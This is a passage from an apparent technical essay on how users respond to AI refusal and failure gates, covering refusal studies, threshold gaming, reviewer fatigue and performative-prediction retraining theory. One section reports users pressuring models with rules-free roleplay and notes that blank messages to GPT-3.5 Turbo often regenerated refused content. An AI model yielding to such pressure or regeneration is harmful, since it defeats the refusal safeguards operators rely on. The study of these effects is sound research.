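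Kireyev analysed 19 samples, each covering one model in one set of conversations, and 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

Simply comparing users who were refused with users who got answers would have overstated the effect of refusals. For Koala-13B, users continued 21 points less often after refusals than after answers, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts. People who sent the kind of prompt that Koala tended to refuse were less likely to continue, however it replied. Operators who compare blocked and unblocked users in their own logs face the same problem, because a gate is designed to block different kinds of cases from those it lets through.

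The effect also depended on who was using the model. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain riskier prompts. An operator therefore can't assume that an estimate from another product applies to its own.

An AI judge then sorted the messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the messages that weren't blank, 58% retried or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying, for example by asking it to play a character without rules. Only 10% moved on to a new topic. Rewording is also normal without a refusal. After an ordinary answer, 83% of follow-up messages repeated or refined the request, but only 6.5% used pressure or tricks.

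Those percentages describe only the people who stayed in the conversation. Kireyev's counts imply that users sent another message in about 14% of the 22,242 refused conversations. In about 11% of all refused conversations, they retried, reworded, applied pressure or sent a blank message. The earlier retry example assumed that every blocked user tried up to five times, which raised the failure rate from 2.7% to 9.3%. If only 11% of blocked users did so, it would rise to 3.5%.

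The 11% is probably an underestimate, because people can also try again in a new conversation. Kireyev matched pairs of near-identical prompts, and in the three largest samples, both prompts came from the same internet address in at least 77% of pairs. Many people evidently submitted almost the same request in several conversations.

Retrying after a refusal can take very little effort. In a sample of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model generate a new reply, and in a spot check that reply frequently contained the content the model had just refused to produce. The same tactic could work on a gate whose score varies from one run to the next, as it may when the score is a language model's stated confidence.

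A moderation tool gave every prompt in this analysis at least a slight risk score, and none of the refusals came from a predictor of wrong answers. Many users of the two websites were enthusiasts or testers. The figure for pressure and tricks is the least likely to apply to failure gates, since a user with a difficult tax question has more to gain from adding facts than from threatening the model. Kireyev did not test whether the reworded requests had a better chance of success, so the data cannot be used to distinguish gaming from improvement.

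### Why counting rewordings can mislead

Users reword requests even when nothing has blocked them. In *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2027) compared the template gallery in Adobe Express, a design tool, with its chat assistant in August 2026. People search the gallery and pick a template, while the chat assistant produces the design they ask for. The reformulation rate was 33.1% in the gallery and 44.4% in chat.

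Liang and colleagues attribute the gap largely to refinement. Someone who rewords a gallery search usually hasn't found what they wanted, whereas a chat user may like the design and ask for a bolder font. Failed searches probably don't explain most of the chat figure, because the assistant searched for templates on only 0.31% of all its prompts. But Adobe's logs did not yet separate refinements from corrections, so the refinement explanation remains an interpretation. The comparison also depends on which prompts count as the assistant's. When prompts from the design editor were included, its reformulation rate was 31.2%, slightly below the gallery's.

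Users often say nothing when an AI fails them, so silence does not show that they are satisfied. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, one of the two collections that Kireyev used. Claude labeled 63% of them as containing failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many people left, and others accepted a confident wrong answer. Even when the user sent more than one message, half of the failures drew no overt sign.

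The labels depend on an AI's judgement, and the conversations date from 2023 and 2024. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the prompts to newer models, the models failed much less often, but most of the failures were still of a kind that users would not have flagged. They left out conversations that began with an immediate refusal, so their figures cover the answers people receive rather than the requests a gate blocks. An operator who used rewording as a measure of failure would count many successful refinements and miss most of the real failures.

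### Rewriting for a new model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from a randomised experiment, that people adapt their wording to the system they are using. In December 2023, the researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt before the image model received it. Participants did not know which one they had.

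People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target image than those using DALL-E 2. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from users writing different prompts for the better model, mostly by trial and error. Automatic rewriting did not replace these changes by users, and it removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3.

An operator who upgrades the system behind a gate should therefore expect changes in both what users request and how likely each request is to fail, even if nobody tells users about the upgrade.

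The rewording in this experiment was a real improvement because the new prompts produced images closer to the target. But the conditions were unusually good for learning. Participants saw an image after every attempt, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of a $4 payment. A gate that only passes or blocks requests gives users much less to learn from, and they learn only how to get requests through it.

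### The GPT-5 router

Users can also respond to routing by overriding the router's choice of model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router's training signals included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

Of those signals, only correctness measures failure directly. A user may switch to the reasoning model because the first answer was wrong, but also out of habit or because they believe slower answers are better. A router trained on switching could therefore learn which requests come from people who like the reasoning model, as well as which requests need it. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the router chose correctly.

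Five days after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that developers were seeing worse performance and that many people blamed the router. The Decoder reported that some users also suspected OpenAI of using it to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money. A brief news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), gives another reason. It reports that the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from less than 1% to 7% in four months, but hurt daily user numbers because people preferred speed to better answers.

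If that account is right, sending more hard cases to a better system can improve answers and still drive people away. But the evidence is weak, because the figures are second-hand and a comparison over time cannot separate the router's effect from everything else that changed when GPT-5 was released.

Paying subscribers kept automatic switching at first, but OpenAI made it optional in March 2026, according to an announcement reposted as Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). By September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) referred to controls for choosing a model and its reasoning effort in text chat. Users who make this choice themselves no longer have to word a request so that a router will classify it as difficult.

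### Thresholds outside AI

Welfare programmes have used score thresholds for much longer than chatbots have. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide which households qualified for social programmes. Local governments collected the data for the score by interviewing households. Around the time local officials received the scoring formula, a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold, with too many households just on the qualifying side.

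This is the pile-up that the best-response model predicts. The jump was larger in places with more competitive mayoral elections, which suggests that politicians seeking votes caused much of it. The closest equivalent for an AI gate may be a developer who edits a template so that thousands of users' requests pass, since one person with access to the formula can change many scores at once.

How much people change their behaviour in response to a decision rule depends on how hard it is to change what the rule measures. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this in a field experiment in Kenya. They paid people according to how they used their smartphones and varied which behaviours earned money. From the responses, they estimated how hard each behaviour was to change, and then built a decision rule that took this into account. When people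 knew the formula, this rule outperformed one built with ordinary machine learning.

The same approach could work for a failure gate. An operator could estimate how much effort it takes to add detail, shorten a request or change its tone, and give less weight to features that users can easily change without improving the request's chance of success. The Kenyan estimates couldn't be reused for this, because making more phone calls and rewriting a prompt take very different kinds of effort.

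*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on Twitter users who were about to post something that an automated system had classified as offensive. One group saw a message asking them to reconsider, but could still post the tweet unchanged. This group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. Part of the reduction came from tweets written after the one that triggered the message.

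This later effect could be valuable for a failure gate. A user who learns from one warning that a request lacks necessary facts may include them next time, which would improve later cases without further intervention. The user could also learn which phrases set off the warning, and Twitter's result doesn't show which of these people would learn from a failure gate.

### Reviewers who get tired

When a gate hands cases to people, the people's reliability can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, a difference of about 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy cases.

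Simple tasks show similar declines. In a dataset of people labelling small pictures, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They built a system that tracks a reviewer's recent accuracy and hands over fewer cases when that accuracy drops. In tests with simulated reviewers, it made better decisions than a system that ignored time.

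These declines came with time spent working, and neither dataset shows how reviewers respond to a change in which cases they receive. A stricter gate would change both the number and the mix of cases. In the running example, suppose the 8,000 blocked cases go to reviewers, who get 5% of them wrong. They make 400 errors and the system makes 200, or 600 in total. Tightening the threshold to 0.1 cuts the system's errors to 50 but sends the reviewers another 1,000 cases. If the extra work raises their error rate to 7%, they make 630 errors and the total rises to 680. The stricter gate increases total errors once the reviewers' error rate exceeds about 6.1%.

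The operator would not see this in the failure rate behind the gate, which falls from 10% to 5%. Reviewers' accuracy could also fall without fatigue if they receive harder cases than before. To distinguish fatigue from harder cases, an operator could give reviewers some cases of known difficulty at different times and under different workloads.

### No one has randomised the threshold

None of these studies randomly varied the threshold of a failure gate and observed how people responded. Twitter randomised whether a warning appeared but not the score that triggered it, and the image experiment randomised the model but didn't block anyone. The experiment that varied language models' abstention thresholds had no users.

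The evidence that these responses exist is therefore stronger than the evidence of their size. People leave after refusals, retry blocked requests and adapt to new systems, and there is little reason to think failure gates would be an exception. But no one has measured the reach in the best-response model (the largest reduction in score that a user would find worthwhile) for any failure gate, so an operator who assumes a value such as 0.1 is guessing.

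Kireyev explains why such experiments are rare for safety refusals. To test a looser policy, a company would have to answer some risky prompts that it would normally refuse, and businesses that rent a model usually cannot adjust its refusals. Loosening a failure gate for low-stakes questions raises fewer ethical problems, because the users affected would get answers that are more likely to be wrong, and the operator could warn them. Randomly loosening the gate would be much harder to justify for an agent that can delete files or send payments.

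Kireyev's method could make the experiment unnecessary, but only if the system sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same kind of request. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in its sample, and its refusals were so predictable that the estimate was too imprecise to use. A gate with a fixed threshold and a score that never varies for the same text would be even more predictable, so its ordinary logs would not contain the variation the method needs.

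## Does a gate retrained on its own data settle down?

An operator who sees more failures among the cases a gate lets through than testing predicted will usually retrain the gate on newer cases. Users respond to each new gate, so retraining can become a loop. Some loops settle within a few rounds, while others run to an extreme or keep changing indefinitely.

### A forecast that changes the failure rate

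In the simplest loop, an operator updates one number, its published forecast θ of the failure rate behind its gate. Suppose a high forecast drives away careful users, whose requests seldom fail, so that the actual failure rate is 0.05 + 0.5θ. After each round, the operator replaces the forecast with the failure rate just observed. Starting from zero, the forecast rises to 0.05, then 0.075, then 0.0875, and approaches 0.10. It settles there because a forecast of 0.10 produces a failure rate of 0.10.

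The loop settles because the slope of 0.5 halves the gap between the forecast and 0.10 in every round. If the failure rate were 0.05 + 1.2θ, each increase in the forecast would cause a larger increase in the failure rate. The forecast would be 0.05, 0.11, 0.18 and 0.27 in the first four rounds and would reach 100% in the ninth.

The slope can also be negative, for example when a high forecast leads users to write clearer requests. If the failure rate is 0.15 − 0.5θ, a forecast that starts at 0 moves to 0.15, 0.075 and 0.1125, overshooting by less each time as it approaches 0.10. With a failure rate of 0.20 − θ, it alternates between 0 and 0.20 forever. When the slope is steeper than −1, the swings grow until the forecast hits a limit.

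*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies the same loop for a model that makes a separate prediction for each case. In its setup, the average outcome is the sum of a part the model cannot influence and the model's prediction times a slope. Retraining to minimise squared error converges only if the slope is between −1 and 1.

Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to estimate the slope. In the first example, the forecast rose by 0.05 and then by 0.025, so the slope is 0.025/0.05, or 0.5. The operator can then go straight to the resting point, which is 0.05/(1 − 0.5), or 0.10. Real data make this less precise. With 2,000 acted-on cases per round, the estimated slope has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, which puts the resting point anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.25. The shortcut fails if the cases are drifting for other reasons, because the ratio of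 the two changes then no longer gives the slope.

### The retraining theorem

Most models have more than one parameter. Retraining such a model means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data collected since the last deployment. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved in *Performative Prediction* that repeated retraining converges when three constants satisfy εβ/γ < 1.

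The sensitivity, ε, is the furthest that the distribution of cases can move per unit of change in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the first forecast example, raising θ by 0.1 changes 5% of outcomes from 0 (success) to 1 (failure). Outcomes therefore move by 0.05 on average, and ε is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.

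Training adjusts the parameters using the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and strength of the adjustment. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much this gradient can change. If either a case or the parameters move by a distance d, the gradient changes by at most βd.

The strong convexity constant, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have. A loss with a large γ is shaped like a steep bowl with an obvious lowest point, while a loss with a γ of zero can have flat stretches. For squared error, (y − θ)², β and γ are both 2, so the ratio εβ/γ in the forecast example is 0.5, the same as the slope.

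The proof compares two models that the operator might deploy, a distance d apart. The cases that follow them differ by at most εd. Let A be the model retrained on the first set of cases, and B the model retrained on the second. At B, the average gradient on the second set is zero, because B is at the bottom of that bowl. On the first set, the average gradient at B can differ from zero by at most β × εd. In a bowl with curvature of at least γ, a gradient that small occurs only within εβd/γ of the lowest point, which is A. (If the parameters have a limited range, the argument needs a small adjustment.)

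Retraining thus brings any two models closer together when εβ/γ is below 1. The Banach fixed-point theorem then implies that there is exactly one model that retraining leaves unchanged. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns error guarantees after the loop has settled, notes that convergence slows as this factor approaches 1. Closing 99% of the gap takes 7 rounds if the factor is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. With a factor of 0.99, an operator who retrained monthly would need about 38 years.

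Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Their example without curvature uses a loss proportional to yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range, and retraining moves θ to −1 whenever y is positive and to 1 whenever y is negative. Unless θ starts at exactly zero, it alternates between the two extremes, however small ε is.

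The theorem assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution of cases. For a finite sample in each round, Perdomo and colleagues proved only that retraining gets close to the stable model, and only if εβ/γ is below one half. The number of samples their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features per case.

### A stable gate may not be a good one

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged because it already has the lowest loss on the data its deployment produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

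The stable and optimal forecasts differ in the first forecast example. The stable forecast of 0.10 has an average squared error of 0.09. A forecast of zero would keep careful users from leaving, which would lower the failure rate to 5% and the squared error to 0.05, the lowest that any forecast can achieve. Zero is therefore the optimal forecast, but it keeps those users only by misleading them about the failure rate. An operator who wants forecasts to match the actual failure rate would have to prefer the stable one.

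Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. An operator can check stability by deploying a model, retraining on the resulting data and seeing whether this produces the same model. Checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce, which the operator has not seen.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes as a case changes. This is reassuring when the response is weak, but L can be large enough to make the bound useless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a problem in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model when each is judged on its own data. This can happen even when εβ/γ is between one half and 1, where retraining is certain to converge, so the operator would be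 retraining towards the worst possible model.

Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to optimise. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami et al., 2025) simulates a group that avoids a loss only if enough members cooperate. Each member sees a forecast of what the others will do, and cooperates only if the group appears to be exactly one cooperator short. The forecaster repeatedly retrains on the group's last choices. When everyone trusts the forecast and belongs to the same group, cooperation ends up below the required level with high probability. The forecast is then perfectly accurate, because it predicts that people will not cooperate and they don't. A failure predictor could become accurate in the same way if a high predicted risk of failure led people to give up on a request they could have improved.

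### A threshold that falls and jumps back

Suppose the running example's 10,000 requests arrive in every round, users can game their scores by up to 0.1, and the operator wants at most 10% of acted-on cases to fail. After each round, the operator tests every threshold in steps of 0.01 on that round's data and deploys the highest one that would have met the target.

On the original data this threshold is 0.20, and gaming then raises the failure rate to 15%, as before. In the new data, all 1,000 gamed requests have a displayed score of exactly 0.20, so the operator sees that a threshold of 0.19 would have excluded them and given a failure rate of 9.5%. But when the operator deploys 0.19, users lower their scores to 0.19, and the failure rate is 14.5%.

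| Round | Threshold | Failure rate expected from the last data | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| 11 | 0.10 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 12 | 0.20 | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The threshold keeps falling by 0.01 a round until it reaches 0.10, where the gate meets its target. At that point, users with real risks between 0.10 and 0.20 all display a score of 0.10, so no displayed scores fall between 0.10 and 0.20. Every threshold in that range would have let through the same requests, with the same 10% failure rate. The operator's rule is to use the highest, 0.20, so the cycle starts again.

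The expected failure rate is 5 percentage points too low in every round. Over a full cycle of 11 rounds, 12.7% of acted-on cases fail, and only one round meets the target. The threshold still cycles, between 0.24 and 0.14, if users improve their requests instead of gaming the gate.

The operator can stop the cycle by choosing the lowest of the tied thresholds. The gate then stays at 0.10 and lets through the same 2,000 requests that a threshold of 0.20 would have let through if nobody had gamed it. The only difference is that half of those users have to reword their requests to be accepted.

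This fix is fragile, though, because with 2,000 acted-on cases, chance will push the measured failure rate above 10% in about half of all rounds. The operator would then lower the threshold to 0.09, which leaves a few requests with displayed scores between 0.19 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.20 now lets through more requests than 0.19, so it no longer ties with lower thresholds. Since it would still have met the target, the operator goes back to it.

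The example also assumes that the operator learns the outcome of every request. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that if the operator learns outcomes only for requests that the gate let through, retraining can go wrong even when nobody responds to the gate.

### Why the theorem does not cover this gate

The cases move too little to explain the cycle. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.21, the users who were gaming the old threshold raise their displayed scores by 0.01. Another 100 requests come within reach of the new threshold, and their displayed scores drop by about 0.1. Averaged over all 10,000 requests, scores move by about 0.002, so the sensitivity is about 0.2 per unit of threshold. That would be within the theorem's limit for any loss with β less than five times γ.

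The result is very different under total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of cases. With a threshold of 0.20, 10% of all requests have a displayed score of exactly 0.20, but essentially none do if the threshold is 0.21 or even 0.2001. Even the smallest change in the threshold moves a tenth of all cases, so the sensitivity per unit of threshold has no upper limit.

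A move from 0.20 to 0.19 is tiny in Wasserstein distance, but it changes whether a gate with a threshold of 0.19 blocks a request or acts on it.

The loss does not meet the theorem's conditions. An acted-on case either fails or does not, and a small change in the threshold usually doesn't change the decision on a given case. The loss for that case therefore stays constant until the threshold crosses its score, then jumps. The jump makes the loss non-smooth, and it isn't strongly convex either, because the flat parts have no curvature.

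Perdomo and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem, in which the loss is well behaved but a small change in the prediction can change the cases abruptly. The same could happen with a gate if a person checks an answer whenever its predicted failure score is 0.5 or more, and checked answers never fail while unchecked ones always do. If the operator retrains using squared error, the score alternates between 1 and 0. No score is stable, because a score of 0.5 or more leads to a check that prevents the failure, and a lower score lets the failure happen.

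Jumps of this kind can be large in real programmes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

In the gaming example, the operator could avoid the cycle by adjusting the threshold gradually. Suppose the operator lowers it each round by however much the actual failure rate exceeded 10%, and raises it when the rate is below 10%. The threshold then goes from 0.20 to 0.15, 0.125 and 0.1125, halving its distance from 0.10 each time. This rule uses only the failure rate observed under the deployed gate, so it doesn't rely on old data to predict what users will do at a different threshold.

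### Slow responses and outside changes

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the cases depend on the previous round's cases as well as on the current model. The condition for convergence becomes ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now also limits how strongly one round's cases affect the next.

The paper shows why the stricter condition is needed with an example much like the forecast loop. Each round's outcome is a constant, plus ε times the previous outcome, plus ε times the current forecast. Retraining sets the forecast equal to the previous outcome, so the two effects add up to a slope of 2ε. With ε at 0.6, the original condition holds, but the slope is 1.2 and the forecast diverges.

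A delay in the response disrupts retraining less. Brown and colleagues analysed a population in which one group reacts to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. Retraining still converges under the original condition, but takes longer. In their simulations, waiting for the slowest group to catch up before retraining always took more time than retraining every round, although it needed fewer retrainings at the two weaker levels of response.

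However, delay can hide a problem from an operator. Suppose users of the gaming gate learn each new threshold one round late. When the operator lowers the threshold to 0.19, the gamed requests still display 0.20, so the gate blocks them and the failure rate is 9.5%. The operator thinks the change worked and keeps the threshold. In the next round, users adjust and the failure rate rises to 14.5%. Each threshold now lasts two rounds, and the failure rate always looks acceptable in the first.

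The simulation used records of 18,357 loan applicants and assumed how they would respond to the model, with three groups reacting at different speeds. At the two weaker levels of response, accuracy became high long before the model's parameters stopped changing. An operator who cares mainly about accuracy may therefore not need to wait for the parameters to settle.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers cases that change partly for outside reasons. If the model influences only part of the shift, the factor εβ/γ shrinks in proportion, so retraining can tolerate a stronger response to the model. But large outside changes move the stable model from one round to the next. Hardt reaches a similar result for the forecast loop, where the effect of the starting point fades with retraining but the model may never settle.

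Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether a population responds in a fixed way, let alone how sensitive the response is. They suggest treating such theorems as conditional statements. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) partly addresses the problem in settings with several decision-makers by estimating sensitivity from changes in the loss gradient during retraining. The estimate is the largest value seen so far, so it could be too low if users have not yet shown their strongest response.

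### Neural networks and non-convex losses

A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem does not apply to predictors built from one. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the predictions. Squared error meets this condition even when the network is complicated.

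In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far the cases move, the chi-squared divergence, which becomes infinite if one distribution includes cases that the other gives no probability. They show that the Wasserstein distance would not be enough by giving an example in which retraining oscillates between two models however low the sensitivity is. The gaming gate does not meet their condition, because each threshold creates a cluster of requests at a single score where other thresholds create none.

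Their model of users is more realistic in one way, since people react to being refused without knowing the exact rule. They had in mind social media users who reword a rejected post. A rejected person in their model draws new values for the features that are easy to change. The probability of rejection is the predictor's score plus a constant δ, so it rises smoothly with the score instead of jumping at a threshold.

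For neural networks, their theorem guarantees that retraining gets close to a stable model if δ is above about 0.67. In an experiment with credit data and a small network, retraining converged as predicted at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. But a δ of 0.67 means every applicant has at least a 67% chance of rejection whatever the model predicts. The guarantee holds because the model has little effect on who gets rejected, so the model would be a very poor gate.

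Other researchers accept a weaker kind of stability. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, look for a model whose average gradient is zero on its own data. Such a model might be the best only among similar models, or not even among those. They proved that updating and redeploying after each small sample leads close to such a model, with an error that grows with the sensitivity and the noise in the gradients. Xie (2025), in *SPRINT-SVRG*, developed a method that converges faster and removes the error caused by noise. Both results require a smooth loss, so neither applies to a gate whose loss jumps.

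### When the response is strong

If εβ/γ is above 1, the operator can change how it retrains the gate. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, which weakens the feedback enough for the loop to settle. In the forecast example with a slope of 1.2, a penalty that halves each new forecast makes the forecast settle at 6.25%. The actual failure rate is then 12.5%, twice the forecast.

This may matter less for a model that scores many cases. If the feedback is equally strong for every case, Hardt's penalised predictions are proportional to the part of the outcome that the model does not influence, so they rank the cases correctly even though the scale is wrong. But if the operator corrects the scale and deploys the corrected scores, people will respond to those scores, and the strong feedback will return.

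Operators can also reuse old data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that training on data from several earlier rounds can converge faster than any of a broad class of methods that use only the latest round. In the example where a person checks answers with high scores, a score based on all past outcomes stops alternating between 0 and 1. Starting from 0, it moves to 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and gradually approaches 0.5.

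Pooling also stops the cycle in the gaming example. If the operator tests thresholds on all past data, including the original test cases, the threshold falls to 0.10 and stays there. It doesn't reach 0.10 until round 1,241, because the gamed requests had higher scores in earlier rounds, which makes every lower threshold look safer than it is. Most of the improvement comes early, with the failure rate down to 11.5% by round 29.

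Farina and Perdomo proved a much more general result for operators willing to randomise. Their method keeps all the models produced during retraining and picks one at random for each deployment. On the data that this mixture produces, no single model would have done noticeably better on average. The result holds however people respond, even if the cases change abruptly. The method uses "no regret" online learning algorithms, which over time do about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

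The retraining methods they analyse still need a convex loss, which rules out the yes-or-no loss of a threshold gate. Because the model is chosen at random, the gate might also allow a request one day and block an identical one the next. A stable mixture of models, like a single stable model, can still have a high failure rate. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable mixtures with fewer deployments, again for convex losses, however the data respond to the deployed model.

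Without randomisation, a stable model can be extremely hard to find. Perdomo and colleagues showed that one exists under fairly mild conditions, even when the response is strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Researchers know of no efficient algorithm for that problem.

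The problem remains hard even with a simple quadratic loss and cases that shift in proportion to the parameters. This is consistent with Hardt's results, which also involve proportional shifts, because the hard problems confine each parameter to a fixed range and let the parameters affect one another. In Hardt's basic model, each case responds only to its own prediction.

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of retraining rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A gate with a single threshold avoids this problem, because an operator could in principle deploy all 101 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and observe each response. An operator who also retrains the predictor behind the gate can't try every setting, because the predictor may have millions of parameters.

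## What can a gate learn about the cases it blocks?

When a gate blocks a case, the operator usually never finds out whether the system would have failed on it. Researchers call outcome data "selective labels" when they exist only for the cases a decision-maker let through. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem in machine learning. Medical statisticians had long studied a related problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they chose to test. Courts face the same problem with bail, because a judge can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from hiring, child welfare, credit and content moderation.

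If a gate is too lenient, the extra failures appear in the operator's logs, but if it is too strict, the logs look normal because blocked cases have no outcomes. In the running example, the gate blocks 1,000 cases scored between 0.2 and 0.3, of which the predictor estimates 250 would fail. If only 50 would fail, the operator loses 950 successes without knowing it, because the logs still show 2,000 acted-on cases and 200 failures.

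Retraining can add to these mistakes. Suppose an operator estimates the failure rate for each type of request from 20 past cases and blocks any type that failed more than 20% of the time. A type with a true failure rate of 15% has about a 17% chance of failing five or more times and being wrongly blocked. A type with a true rate of 25% has about a 41% chance of failing four or fewer times and being wrongly allowed. The operator will eventually catch the wrongly allowed types because the system keeps failing on them. The wrongly blocked types produce no new data, so they stay blocked however often the operator retrains.

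Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of cases. If a gate passed one in ten cases of a given kind, each passed case could count ten times. But a gate with a fixed threshold passes no cases above it, so it has no outcomes from those cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the data include everything that influenced the original decisions.

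### A lender that sees only its approved loans

Valdrighi and colleagues use the example of a lender to show how far wrong retraining can go. Of the lender's applicants, 90% are type −1 and 10% are type +1, and all of them would repay a loan. The lender's model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and a maximum B. It predicts that an applicant of type x will repay with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender approves the loan if this is at least 50%.

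When θ is 0, everyone gets a prediction of 50%. Raising θ increases the prediction for type +1 and lowers it for type −1. A lender who saw every outcome would choose 0, because any increase would make the predictions worse for 90% of applicants and better for only 10%.

But a lender who starts with any θ above 0 approves only type +1. They all repay, so a higher θ always fits the data from approved loans better, and the first retraining moves θ to B. If B is 5, the model now gives type −1 a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would have repaid.

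This value is as far from the right one as the range allows, and the applicants never changed in response to the model. Retraining on every applicant's outcome would have reached 0 in one round. The example is artificial in that the model has no constant term, so it cannot represent that everyone repays. Even its best version gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. A more flexible model might do better, but its predictions for type −1 would be guesses, because the approved loans contain no evidence about that type.

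### Assuming the worst about blocked cases

Valdrighi and colleagues propose robust retraining, which uses what the operator does know about blocked cases. A lender still sees a rejected applicant's features, and may know enough to bound the chance of repayment between, say, 10% and 40%. For approved applicants, the method trains on the real outcomes. For rejected ones, it uses the highest average loss that any probability within the bounds could produce. The average loss is linear in the probability, so its highest value is always at one end of the range.

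To keep the loss strongly convex and easy to minimise, the method replaces the higher of the two end values with a smooth formula that always exceeds it. This makes its predictions less pessimistic than the strict worst case. For a single rejected applicant with bounds of 10% and 40%, the strict worst case would lead to a prediction of 40%, while the smooth formula leads to about 27%, close to the middle of the range.

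Robust retraining helps in the two-type example even if the lender knows nothing about rejected applicants and has to use bounds of 0% and 100%. It moves θ to about 0.11 instead of B, so the model is close to the right one. But the model still gives type −1 applicants a 47% chance of repaying, which is below 50%, so the lender keeps rejecting all of them and makes the wrong decision for 90% of applicants.

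The lender can narrow the bounds if similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. If approved applicants with certain features repay 60% of the time, the repayment rate for applicants one unit away must be between 45% and 75%. As long as the model doesn't affect repayment, each new round of approvals can only tighten these bounds.

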